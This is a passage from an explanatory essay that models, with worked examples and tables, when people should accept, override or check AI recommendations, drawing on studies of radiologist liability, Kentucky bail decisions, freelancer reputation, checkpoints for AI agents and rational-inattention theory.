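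As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving the more distorting recommendation less often, or having the algorithm give none when its prediction is uncertain. In their example, the algorithm's evidence and the judge's own evidence each run from 0 to 1, and the chance of a bad outcome is the average of the two. Wrongly releasing and wrongly jailing someone each carry a loss of 1, so the judge should release when the average is at most 0.5. If the algorithm's evidence is 0.51, it recommends jail, but the judge should still release if their own evidence is at most 0.49. If a wrong release against the recommendation carries an extra loss of 1, however, the judge releases only up to about 0.16. If the algorithm withholds scores near the middle, the judge treats its evidence as 0.5, feels no extra loss, and releases up to 0.5, close to the correct 0.49. For a judge who doesn't feel the extra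 loss, hiding the score would only discard information.

The clerk's office could try the same thing by hiding labels whose confidence is below the acceptance threshold. The clerk would have solved those reports anyway, and without a label there is nothing to override. However, the clerk would lose any help the label might have given in solving them.

### How jurors treat doctors who reject AI advice

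Medical malpractice provides the most direct evidence that people punish wrong overrides more than wrong acceptances. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors, reading about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality. In one of the two cases, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

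The gap between the last two figures, about 25 percentage points, corresponds to δ. Most of it comes from the harsher treatment of radiologists who disagreed with the AI. Agreeing with the AI protected radiologists little, and *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that this protection was not statistically significant compared with having no AI.

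When jurors learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong, the share who sided with the patient after both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed fell from half to one third. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that knowing its error rate makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

Jurors also consider how much work went into the decision. Much of the same team later gave 282 participants the brain-bleed case in two versions, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In both, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist overruled it. Grayson Baird, a co-author, describes the radiologist's position this way: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." When the radiologist had read the scan only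 once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. In the clerk's terms, the radiologist can reduce δ by taking on more λ, so someone who wants to override safely may have to bear both.

A missed bleed is an unusual case because the AI flagged a danger and the radiologist dismissed it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) separated the effect of following the AI from the effect of following normal practice. Participants read about a cancer patient for whom a hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a much larger, nonstandard one. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated,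 from 1 to 7, the extent to which a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German adults and German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose gives the nonstandard one, so comparing acceptance with rejection of the same advice mixes the effect of rejecting it with the effect of the dose. The table therefore groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

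| Raters | Standard dose, AI followed | Standard dose, AI rejected | Nonstandard dose, AI followed | Nonstandard dose, AI rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the physicians' third rating as 60.07, which must be 6.07 on a seven-point scale.)

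Every group rated a doctor higher for following the AI than for giving the same dose against its advice. Among US adults in 2020, the difference was 1.22 points for either dose. By 2023 it was 0.42 points, about a third as large. On these figures, the penalty for rejecting the AI shrank a good deal, although the overall pattern held up, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise. It isn't clear whether attitudes changed or the samples differed. For the German physicians, the difference was clear only for the nonstandard dose, where a doctor who rejected the AI's advice could cite neither ordinary practice nor the AI as a defence.

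All these experiments used invented cases and collected ratings or mock verdicts, which are very different from real judgments. In these cases, the patient had also already been harmed. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may still face less legal risk overall by rejecting its advice, because the patient is then less likely to be harmed. The same is true of the clerk's formula, where a high *q* makes the penalty unlikely. The experiments show that δ is probably positive in medicine, but they did not measure how much doctors change their decisions to avoid it.

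People can also use an adviser to share the blame for a bad choice, though an AI may be slightly less useful for this than a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants who judged someone for following selfish advice placed a little more responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI (37.8 vs. 35.7). But they did not punish the decision-maker any less for following a human.

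### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines whether such costs change real decisions, using data on about 131,000 bail decisions. Judges in Kentucky already had access to an algorithm's rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The state did not change how it calculated the ratings. If recommendations influence judges only by giving them information, this one should have made no difference to judges who already knew the rating.

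Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Albright also compared defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points, partly because judges responded to the ratings. The remaining 6.2 points are a roughly 40% increase on a base of 16%.

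The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases and, after adjusting for the rest, puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for defendants near the line. Albright also looked at people facing minor charges with no risk factors, because judges would have learned nothing new from their ratings. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points for them too.

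Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame. If a judge released someone who then committed a crime, the judge could point to the legislature's advice. This lowers the penalty for a wrong acceptance, whereas δ raises the penalty for a wrong override, but the effect on the decision is the same. The formula for the clerk still works if β stands for the penalty for a wrong acceptance and δ for the extra penalty for a wrong override. Paperwork is unlikely to explain the result, since a judge could override by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to a court officer on the phone.

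Some judges may have become more lenient out of respect for the law rather than fear of blame. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail in 32% of all cases, and the legislature was now recommending it for 90%, which some judges may have taken as a legitimate instruction to be more lenient. Albright's comparison rules out new information about risk as the main cause, but it can't easily distinguish deference to the law from the protection it gave judges against blame.

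Judges also continued to override often. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose 15 points from 31%, which still left more than half without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on risk algorithms in criminal courts and conclude that the algorithms have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges override them often. The lopsided penalties that McLaughlin and Spiess describe offer one explanation. In Kentucky the algorithm recommended the risky option, so a judge who overrode it was choosing the safe one, and hardly anyone would ever know if that was a mistake.

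### When accepting is the costlier choice

Following an AI can also damage a person's reputation. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to each sort fifty blurred photographs into sixteen categories. Workers chose a category for each photograph, then saw the AI's recommendation and could switch if it differed from their answer. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. Workers earned $10, and about 30% would be invited back at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist.

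Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see. For one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told every worker that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
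|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Share of workers more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. They just rejected more of its advice, even though no worker in the experiment was more accurate unaided than the AI. Half of these workers also learned that Almog had assured the specialist of their good track records. This made no difference, and some said it raised expectations they tried to meet by using the AI less.

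The workers' fear of looking bad seems to have been reasonable. Almog later paid returning workers to score other workers' records, and paid them more if they picked people who went on to be accurate. The scorers still took off 0.36 points for each percentage point increase in how often a worker switched to the AI's answer, and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. At that rate, a worker who wanted the highest score should switch only when the AI's answer is at least 36 percentage points more likely to be right than their own.

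This penalty raises the clerk's threshold. Suppose the office can see which labels the clerk accepts without reading the report, and the clerk loses *v* in reputation for each one. The threshold becomes *a* − (λ − *v*)/(1 + β). With *v* = 0.4, it rises from 0.775 to 0.875. If *v* is greater than λ, the threshold exceeds the clerk's own accuracy of 0.9, and the clerk will solve some reports even though the AI is more likely to be right and accepting would save effort.

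A person can face pressure both against relying on AI and against overriding it. Almog cites research by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought less of colleagues who relied on generative AI, while the mock jurors were harder on radiologists who had rejected an AI's correct finding. Which pressure is stronger depends partly on who is watching. A jury penalises wrong overrides because it sees only cases that went badly, whereas a manager with a dashboard sees how often someone follows the AI across all cases.

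Accepting a recommendation can also take more effort than overriding it. A doctor who gets a warning about a drug interaction has already chosen the drug. Dismissing the warning may take one click, whereas heeding it means finding another drug or changing the dose, and doctors dismiss most such warnings. The clerk would be in a similar position if the software showed the AI's label only after the clerk had entered a category. Accepting the AI's label would then take extra work, and keeping the original category would not.

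## When checking a recommendation is worth the effort

The acceptance threshold of 77.5% assumes that the clerk either submits the AI's label without checking it or ignores it and works out the category alone. But the clerk can also check the label first. If the AI suggests "fall", the clerk can skim the report for somebody falling, submit the label if somebody does, and work out the category alone only if nobody does.

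Checking a label takes effort and can miss an error. We now ignore the paperwork of overriding and use *k* for the effort of one check, and φ for the probability that a check catches a wrong label. Suppose that for the clerk *k* is 0.1, a fifth of the effort of solving, and φ is 0.8. Assume for now that a check never casts doubt on a right label.

| What happens when the clerk checks | Probability | Average payoff |
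|---|---|---|
| The label is right | *p* | 1 − *k* |
| The label is wrong and the check catches it | (1 − *p*)φ | (1 + β)*a* − β − λ − *k* |
| The label is wrong and the check misses it | (1 − *p*)(1 − φ) | −β − *k* |

A clerk who accepted the label unread would save *k* every time, but would get −β on the wrong labels that a check would have caught. Catching one of these is therefore worth (1 + β)*a* − λ, and checking beats accepting when

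(1 − *p*) · φ · [(1 + β)*a* − λ] > *k*.

For the clerk, the expression in square brackets is 4 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 3.1. This is the gain from catching an error, because the clerk avoids a certain loss of 3 and instead solves the report for an expected gain of 0.1. A check catches only 80% of errors, so it gains an average of 0.8 × 3.1 = 2.48 for each wrong label. Checking is worth the 0.1 it takes in effort when more than 0.1/2.48, or about 4%, of the labels are wrong. The clerk should therefore check labels marked below about 96% and accept the rest.

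At very low confidence, checking wastes time because the clerk will probably have to solve the report anyway. With the clerk's numbers, the expected utility of checking is 1.52*p* − 0.62, which is less than the 0.1 from solving when *p* is below about 47%.

| AI's confidence | Accept | Check | Solve | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.10 | Accept |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.10 | Check |
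| 80% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Check |
| 60% | −0.60 | 0.29 | 0.10 | Check |
| 40% | −1.40 | −0.01 | 0.10 | Solve |

The clerk now checks labels on both sides of the old 77.5% threshold, which replaces most of the blind acceptance and most of the solving from scratch. On reports marked 80%, which the clerk used to accept, final accuracy rises from 80% to 94.4%. Checking is also more accurate than solving all of these reports from scratch, which would give 90%, because it keeps the AI's right answers and lets the clerk try to replace most of the wrong ones.

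In the earlier example, the clerk had 60 reports marked 95%, 20 marked 80% and 20 marked 60%. Suppose the clerk now checks all 100, finds 12 errors and solves only those 12 reports. About 96 final answers are right, and total utility is 67. The best policy without checking was to solve 20 reports, which gave 91 right answers and a total utility of 54.

The clerk still gives up some accuracy to save effort, but less than without checks, when the loss could reach 12.5 percentage points on a report. Between 47% and 64% confidence, solving would be more accurate than checking, by at most 4.7 points. Above 96%, where the clerk accepts labels unread, checking would raise accuracy by at most 3 points.

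The option to check also explains why a careful person would want to look at an important case even when the AI is very likely to be right. The acceptance threshold never rises above the clerk's own accuracy of 90%, however high the stakes. The limit for checking isn't capped this way, and rises from 96% when β = 3 to 98.5% when β = 9 and 99.9% when β = 99. As the stakes rise, the clerk should check almost every label, even when the AI is far more accurate than the clerk.

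The value of *a* in the brackets is probably too high. It is the clerk's accuracy on reports that the AI got wrong, and people tend to do worse on those reports too. If all those reports are like the rambling account from earlier, with *a* = 0.7 and λ = 1, catching an error is worth only 1.8 and the limit for checking drops to 93%.

### False alarms, and why two labels are different

A clerk who skims a report may miss the sentence in which somebody falls and reject a label that was right. The clerk then solves a report that needed no solving, and has a one in ten chance of replacing the right label with a wrong one. With the clerk's numbers, each false alarm turns a payoff of 1 into an expected 0.1. If a fraction *f* of right labels set off a false alarm, checking beats accepting when

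(1 − *p*) · φ · [(1 + β)*a* − λ] − *p* · *f* · [(1 + β)(1 − *a*) + λ] > *k*.

A false-alarm rate of 5% lowers the clerk's limit only slightly, from 96% to about 94%, because solving after a false alarm usually brings the clerk back to the right label. But false alarms make the check much less informative. Out of a thousand labels marked 94%, a check would catch 48 of the 60 wrong ones and also cast doubt on 47 of the 940 right ones, so about half of the clerk's suspicions would be unfounded.

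When a task has only two possible labels, finding an error also reveals the answer. If the AI recommends rejecting a loan and a check shows that this is wrong, the right answer is to approve it. The person doesn't have to solve anything, so catching an error is worth the full 1 + β. With the clerk's other numbers unchanged and no false alarms, the limit for checking rises only slightly, to 97%. The bottom of the range changes more, because checking is now worth 0.8*p* + 0.1. This is always more than the 0.1 from solving, so the person never solves from scratch.

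That conclusion depends on the check being reliable. If 5% of right labels cause a false alarm, the person should switch to the other label without first solving the case only if that label is at least 77.5% likely to be right, the same threshold as for accepting a recommendation. The other label meets this threshold when the AI's confidence was below about 82%. Above that, too many of the alarms are false, and the person should solve the case before switching.

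Many tasks with two labels probably also lack a check that takes less effort than solving them. Asking whether a loan application deserves rejection is the same as asking whether to approve or reject it. If checking takes as much effort as solving and goes wrong equally often, the two are the same act. All six datasets in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had two possible answers, so leaving out checks may have mattered less there than it does for the clerk.

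After a failed check, the software could shorten the clerk's search through those nineteen categories. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a method that displays a set of labels instead of a single one. The method sizes the sets so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the right label. If such a list appeared after a failed check and halved the work of solving, the clerk would check labels with confidence between 39% and 96%, instead of between 47% and 96%. The upper limit barely moves because high-confidence labels rarely fail the check, so the clerk would rarely use the list.

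But as Hullman and colleagues point out, a list doesn't show which of its labels is most likely, and its 90% guarantee is an average over many cases. For a particular kind of report, the list may include the correct label far less often. A calibrated probability is easier to act on because people can weigh it against how serious an error would be in their own situation, as the clerk does here.

### How checking collapses

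Checking stops being worthwhile when it costs too much, catches too little, or has too few errors to find. The clerk's range narrows quickly as checks get worse:

| Cost of a check (*k*) | Share of errors caught (φ) | The clerk checks labels marked between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 47% and 96% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 61% and 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 74% and 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 71% and 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 76% and 84% |
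| 0.3 | 0.4 | Never |

The range always shrinks towards 77.5%, the confidence at which the clerk is indifferent between accepting and solving, because checking compares best with those two options there. If *t* is the acceptance threshold, the range disappears when *k*/φ reaches (1 + β)*t*(1 − *t*), which is about 0.70 for the clerk. The original single-threshold model then describes the clerk's choice correctly.

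A low φ may be the most common of these problems, because a check tests whether the label fits the report, and some wrong labels fit well. Suppose a pallet knocks a worker over, which the office's rules classify as "struck by object", but the AI proposes "fall". The clerk skims the report, sees that the worker fell, and submits the wrong category. A check that catches nearly all absurd labels may catch very few plausible ones, so φ depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes as well as on the clerk's diligence. An explanation that helps people find errors can make checks easier or more reliable.

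Even a good check isn't worth the effort when errors are rare enough. If the clerk checks a hundred labels marked 99%, the checks use up 10 units of utility in effort and save about 2.5. Checking would be worthwhile only if each check took less than 0.025 units, a twentieth of the effort of solving.

An office that buys a better AI can therefore end up with more misfiled reports. Suppose the old system labels every report with 95% confidence and the new one with 97%, and both are calibrated. The clerk checks every label from the old system and gets 98.6% of reports right, but has no reason to check the new system's labels and so gets 97% right. The clerk's utility per report rises from 0.82 to 0.88, while the number of misfiled reports rises from 14 in a thousand to 30.

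### Checking work that has many steps

Someone who asks an AI agent to book a trip or fill a shopping cart has to decide when to check its work, because the agent carries out many steps and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. Checking after every step takes about as long as doing the job by hand. Checking only at the end can mean searching the whole job for the mistake, then waiting while the agent repeats most of it.

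Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial AI agents on five tasks, including converting invoices into a spreadsheet and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Apart from one practice task, participants checked the work only after the agent had finished. They usually confirmed whether the result was right, diagnosed where it had gone wrong, told the agent how to correct the mistake, and waited while it redid the remaining steps. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end. One also said doing the whole job by hand would be better than checking after each step.

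Their model finds the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next look after step *j*. If *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time needed to finish from step *j*, the expected time from step *i* is

time to confirm step *j* + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* where the first error could occur, of P(first error at *m*) × [time to diagnose, correct and redo + *V*(*m* − 1)].

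Diagnosing means inspecting every step from *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing means repeating every step from *m* to *j*, so both take longer when checkpoints are far apart. The program starts from the last step, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each earlier position.

Suppose an agent completes a shopping task in eight steps of 20 seconds each. If it goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to repeat seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent repeats only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. If the agent instead goes wrong at step 7, the check after step 4 saves no repeated steps, though it leaves the user fewer steps to search for the error.

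Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents, which let them control where the errors occurred. The tasks were shopping (8 steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success), image editing (12 steps at 91%) and Overcooked (16 steps at 93%). At these rates, an agent completes a whole task without error about a third of the time. Each participant did every task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

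| | Change in time with the model's checkpoints |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −13.5% (from 265 to 229 seconds) |
| Error in an early step | about −29% |
| Error in a middle step | about −2% |
| Error in a late step | +4.5% |

With intermediate checks, participants checked more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there were fewer new steps to review. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. Most of the time saved came from having the agent redo less work. Waiting for the agent took up 78% of the total time and diagnosing errors only 9%, although participants complained about diagnosing errors most.

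The saving of 13.5% probably overstates what users would gain in practice. Every pair of runs in the comparison contained an error, but the model's success rates imply that about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, an intermediate check only takes time. Participants compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so the experiment also can't show whether the calculated timing was better than, say, one check halfway through.

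Those success rates matched agents that completed only about 30% of benchmark tasks. With a 99% success rate per step, an agent would finish a twelve-step task without error 89% of the time, and fewer checks would be worthwhile under the same model. The harm from each error might then matter more than the number of errors. The model counts only time and assumes that the user eventually finds and repairs every mistake, so it has no equivalent of the clerk's β. But if an agent emails the wrong person or permanently deletes a file, the user can't undo the mistake by repeating the step. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for such actions, however accurate the agent is.

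People may also resist a schedule of checks that correctly reflects where the agent is likely to fail. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often failed at that task. Even with checks, participants in the first study missed an existing error in 5 of the 40 runs, though in two of those it was debatable whether the agent's choice of hotel was a mistake.

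### Choosing how closely to look

The clerk's check takes a fixed effort of 0.1 and catches 80% of errors. In practice, the clerk can skim a report or read it closely. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same condition for when checking is worthwhile, but assumes that more effort catches a larger share of errors, with diminishing returns.

Rational inattention, a theory that grew out of the economist Christopher Sims's work on costly information processing, gives people even more freedom. They can choose what to pay attention to and how closely, and they pay in proportion to the uncertainty this removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If a person gives the possible answers probabilities μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the entropy is

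*H* = −(μ₁ ln μ₁ + μ₂ ln μ₂ + …).

It is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone who considers every answer equally likely. With two answers at 50% each, it is 0.69.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Human and Machine* (2024), apply the theory to a person who gets help from a machine. In their main model there are two possible answers. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each unit of uncertainty costs θ to remove. The person then has a target level of certainty,

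e^(1/θ) / (e^(1/θ) + 1).

If θ = 0.5, the target is 88%. Someone who starts out 50% sure looks closely enough to end up 88% sure of whichever answer they choose. This removes 0.33 units of uncertainty and takes 0.16 units of effort. Someone who starts out 70% sure also reaches 88%, but with only 0.12 units of effort. Someone who is already more than 88% sure doesn't look at all.

So a hint that moves someone from 50% to 70% doesn't change their final accuracy, because they use the hint to save attention. A manager who measured only accuracy would conclude that the hint had done nothing, even though it had made the person's work easier.

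The same target explains why advice can't lower accuracy here if the person interprets it correctly. Someone who starts between 12% and 88% is right 88% of the time without advice. Whatever belief the advice leads to, they will still be right at least 88% of the time, because either they look until they reach the target or the advice has already taken them past it. Someone who starts at 95% is right 95% of the time by always giving the same answer. Advice changes their belief in individual cases but not on average, so they could keep giving that answer and still be right 95% of the time.

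*Human and Machine* reports that certain kinds of error can still become more common, and that people may work harder with the machine than without it. Suppose a busy doctor with θ = 1, and so a target of 73% certainty, has to decide whether patients have a disease that affects one in five of them. Without a machine, the doctor is already 80% sure that any given patient is healthy, so the doctor calls everyone healthy and examines nobody. If a machine correctly clears 60% of patients, half of the rest have the disease, so the doctor examines the rest closely enough to be 73% sure of each diagnosis.

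| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctor examines | 0% | 40% |
| Right decisions | 80% | 89.2% |
| Healthy patients called ill (share of all patients) | 0% | 5.4% |
| Ill patients called healthy (share of all patients) | 20% | 5.4% |

With the machine's help, the doctor makes far fewer mistakes overall, but has more work to do and now makes some false positives, where before there were none. *Human and Machine* finds that people put in this extra effort when they are most short of attention, for example because of time pressure or multitasking. Such people had given up on looking before the machine narrowed down the cases.

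The machine in this example never clears a patient who is ill, but Boyacı and colleagues show that accuracy also can't fall if the machine makes errors at rates the person knows, or if there are three possible answers that matter equally.

### How advice can stop worthwhile checking

Chen, Lin and Huang's *Does AI Help or Harm?* extends the two-answer result much further. The paper separates decision quality, which is the average payoff from the final decision, from the person's own utility, which is that payoff minus the cost of attention. This distinction makes sense when the decision affects other people but only the decision-maker bears the effort. Chen and colleagues prove that when the world has only two possible states, no advice can lower the decision quality of a rational person who interprets it correctly. This holds for any payoffs, any number of actions, and a wide class of attention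 costs that includes the entropy cost.

With three states, advice can do harm. The paper's example is a clinician deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 for the 30% of patients who are low-risk, 3 for the 10% who are severe, and −3 for the remaining 60%, for whom it is unsuitable. Not treating is worth 0, and the attention needed to remove each unit of uncertainty subtracts 1 from the payoff.

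Treating everyone would have an average value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2, so a clinician who learned nothing would treat nobody. Looking is still worthwhile, mainly because of the severe patients. The clinician reaches a decision quality of 0.364, and subtracting an average of 0.244 for attention leaves a utility of 0.120.

Now an AI tells the clinician, with perfect accuracy and no effort on the clinician's part, whether the patient is severe. If so, the clinician treats. If not, treatment would benefit one third of the remaining patients by 1 and harm two thirds by 3. Sorting these patients perfectly would gain only 0.33 per patient, while removing all the uncertainty would take effort equivalent to a loss of 0.64. A less thorough check isn't worth the effort either, so the clinician stops checking and treats none of them.

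The treatment rates follow from the model's solution:

| | Share of patients | Value of treating | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Unsuitable | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

The AI finds the 14% of severe patients whom the clinician used to miss, and no unsuitable patient gets the treatment any more. But all the low-risk patients who used to benefit from the treatment now go without it. Decision quality falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300. The clinician's own utility rises from 0.120 to 0.300, because the clinician no longer devotes any attention to the decision.

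Before the clinician had the AI, looking for severe patients also turned up low-risk ones who would benefit. The AI now does the more valuable part of that search, which leaves the clinician with too little reason to do the rest. This happens even though the AI is always right and the clinician reasons correctly and doesn't trust it too much.

With two states, this can't happen because there is only one distinction to look for. Advice can change how closely the clinician looks at it, but there is no other useful distinction to leave unexamined. *Does AI Help or Harm?* gives a general test, based on the decision quality a person would reach from every possible starting belief. Advice moves a person from their starting belief to one of several new ones, which average out to the original. It does harm when decision quality at the original belief is higher than the average quality at the new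 ones. In the example, quality with advice is 3 for the 10% of patients whom the AI identifies as severe and 0 for the other 90%, giving an average of 0.3.

A better AI can make decisions worse at first. Suppose an AI identifies severe patients only some of the time and otherwise gives no advice. As it gives this advice more often, decision quality falls steadily from 0.364 to 0.300. If the developers then improve the AI so that it reveals the exact condition of more and more patients, quality rises to 0.6, the maximum achievable. Quality returns to 0.364 only once the AI does this for about one patient in five. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever harmful advice is possible, an AI can be made more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them.

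Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. In an extension of the model, the clinician has to attend to the AI's output as well as to the patient. The clinician ignores output that is too hard to interpret and examines the patient as before, but uses output that is easy to interpret and may then stop examining the patient. Making the case itself easier to check, by contrast, lowers *k* in the clerk's formula and leads to more checking.

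When the task is to choose the right label, advice can lower quality only under narrower conditions. With entropy costs, Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers quality if every label matters equally, however many there are. If some labels matter more than others, advice can lower quality only when there are at least four. In their example, a triage system has three serious categories, for which a right answer is worth 30, and a routine one, for which it is worth 5. Without advice, the person considers only the serious categories, even though 62% of cases are routine. When the AI suggests that a case is more likely to be routine, the person starts using the routine label and pays less attention to telling the serious ones apart. The example proves that advice can do harm, but quality falls by only 0.6%.

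The clerk's twenty categories all carry the same reward and penalty, so this result implies that the AI should never lower the clerk's accuracy. Yet when every label was marked 80% and the clerk could only accept or solve, accuracy dropped from 90% to 80%. The two models give different answers because the clerk has to choose between fixed amounts of effort. In the rational inattention model, the clerk could be slightly less attentive after seeing the label and still be as accurate as before.

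Boyacı and colleagues show how much depends on this in an appendix. They replace flexible attention with a test that costs 0.1 and is right 70% of the time. Someone who starts at 50% takes one test and is right 70% of the time. Now suppose a free and perfectly accurate machine rules out one of the two answers in a sixth of cases and otherwise moves the person's belief to 60%. At 60%, another test would raise accuracy by exactly 0.1, so it is no longer worth more than its cost. If the person stops there, overall accuracy is 5/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 1 = 66.7%. (At exactly 60% the person is indifferent, but a machine that moved them to 61% would make stopping strictly better and leave accuracy at 68%.)

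Boyacı and colleagues think a model isn't credible if it predicts that free, accurate information makes people less accurate. They use the example to justify modeling attention as flexible instead. But many real checks come in fixed amounts. A doctor either orders a scan or doesn't, and a clerk either opens an attachment or doesn't. For such checks, the two-state guarantee doesn't hold, and the fixed-cost model seems more realistic.

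The office that upgraded from a 95% accurate AI to a 97% accurate one had the same problem. Its clerk had only one kind of check, and once the labels improved, checking was no longer worth an effort of 0.1. If the office could reduce that effort to below about 0.074, for example by highlighting the relevant sentence in each report, the clerk would start checking again, and accuracy would rise from 97% to about 99%.

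## Trust in the AI's confidence and in one's own judgement

The acceptance threshold compares the chance that the AI's label is right with the chance that the clerk would be. The clerk knows neither. The screen shows a figure for the first, which may be wrong, and few offices tell their staff how many reports they misfile, so the second is a guess. If *p̂* is the chance the clerk gives the label and *â* is the accuracy the clerk expects of their own work, the clerk accepts when

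*p̂* ≥ *â* − λ/(1 + β).

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic view in human–computer interaction research that people decide whether to delegate by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. The comparison also includes a discount for effort.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, call trust calibrated when it matches what the AI can do. A person's trust can be badly calibrated even when the AI's confidence is well calibrated, as when a clerk reads an accurate 80% as "probably wrong". The formula also requires the clerk to judge their own accuracy correctly.

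Suppose a clerk is right on 75% of reports but believes the figure is 90%. The clerk accepts only labels marked 77.5% or higher, when the correct threshold is 62.5%, and so rejects useful labels in between. For a label marked 70%, accepting is worth −0.2. The clerk expects solving the report to be worth 0.1, but it is actually worth −0.5. When labels are marked between 75% and 77.5%, the clerk does the extra work and also gets fewer reports right than by accepting them.

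Another clerk really is right 90% of the time, but works with an AI that shows 90% confidence in labels that are right only 70% of the time. The clerk accepts these labels, expecting to gain an average of 0.6 per report, but loses an average of 0.2. Solving the reports personally would have gained an average of 0.1.

The two errors can cancel out. If the overconfident clerk works with the overconfident AI, the clerk accepts the labels marked 90%. This is the right choice, because those labels are correct 70% of the time, which is above the 62.5% threshold the clerk should use. If a trainer then explains that labels marked 90% are correct only 70% of the time, the clerk will start solving those reports and do worse.

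Overconfidence also offsets the effect of effort. Effort lowers this clerk's threshold by 12.5 points and overconfidence raises it by 15, so it ends up 2.5 points above their real accuracy. A researcher who saw only which labels the clerk accepted would see that the clerk accepts roughly when the AI is more accurate, and might conclude that effort has no effect. For the same reason, people who accept too few labels may still be influenced by effort.

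If the clerk can check labels, a mistaken belief about the AI does more damage than a mistaken belief about oneself. A clerk who is right 75% of the time should check labels when the AI's stated confidence is 95% or lower, and for a clerk who is right 90% of the time the limit is 96%, so misjudging oneself hardly matters. But if the AI shows 97% on labels that are right 85% of the time, the clerk accepts them unread and gets an average of 0.4, when checking would have brought 0.67.

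### Less effort, and still too much overriding

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports an experiment that shows both kinds of trust in the same people. In it, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Each statement appeared beside an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of a $20 prize, and saw the correct answer after every statement.

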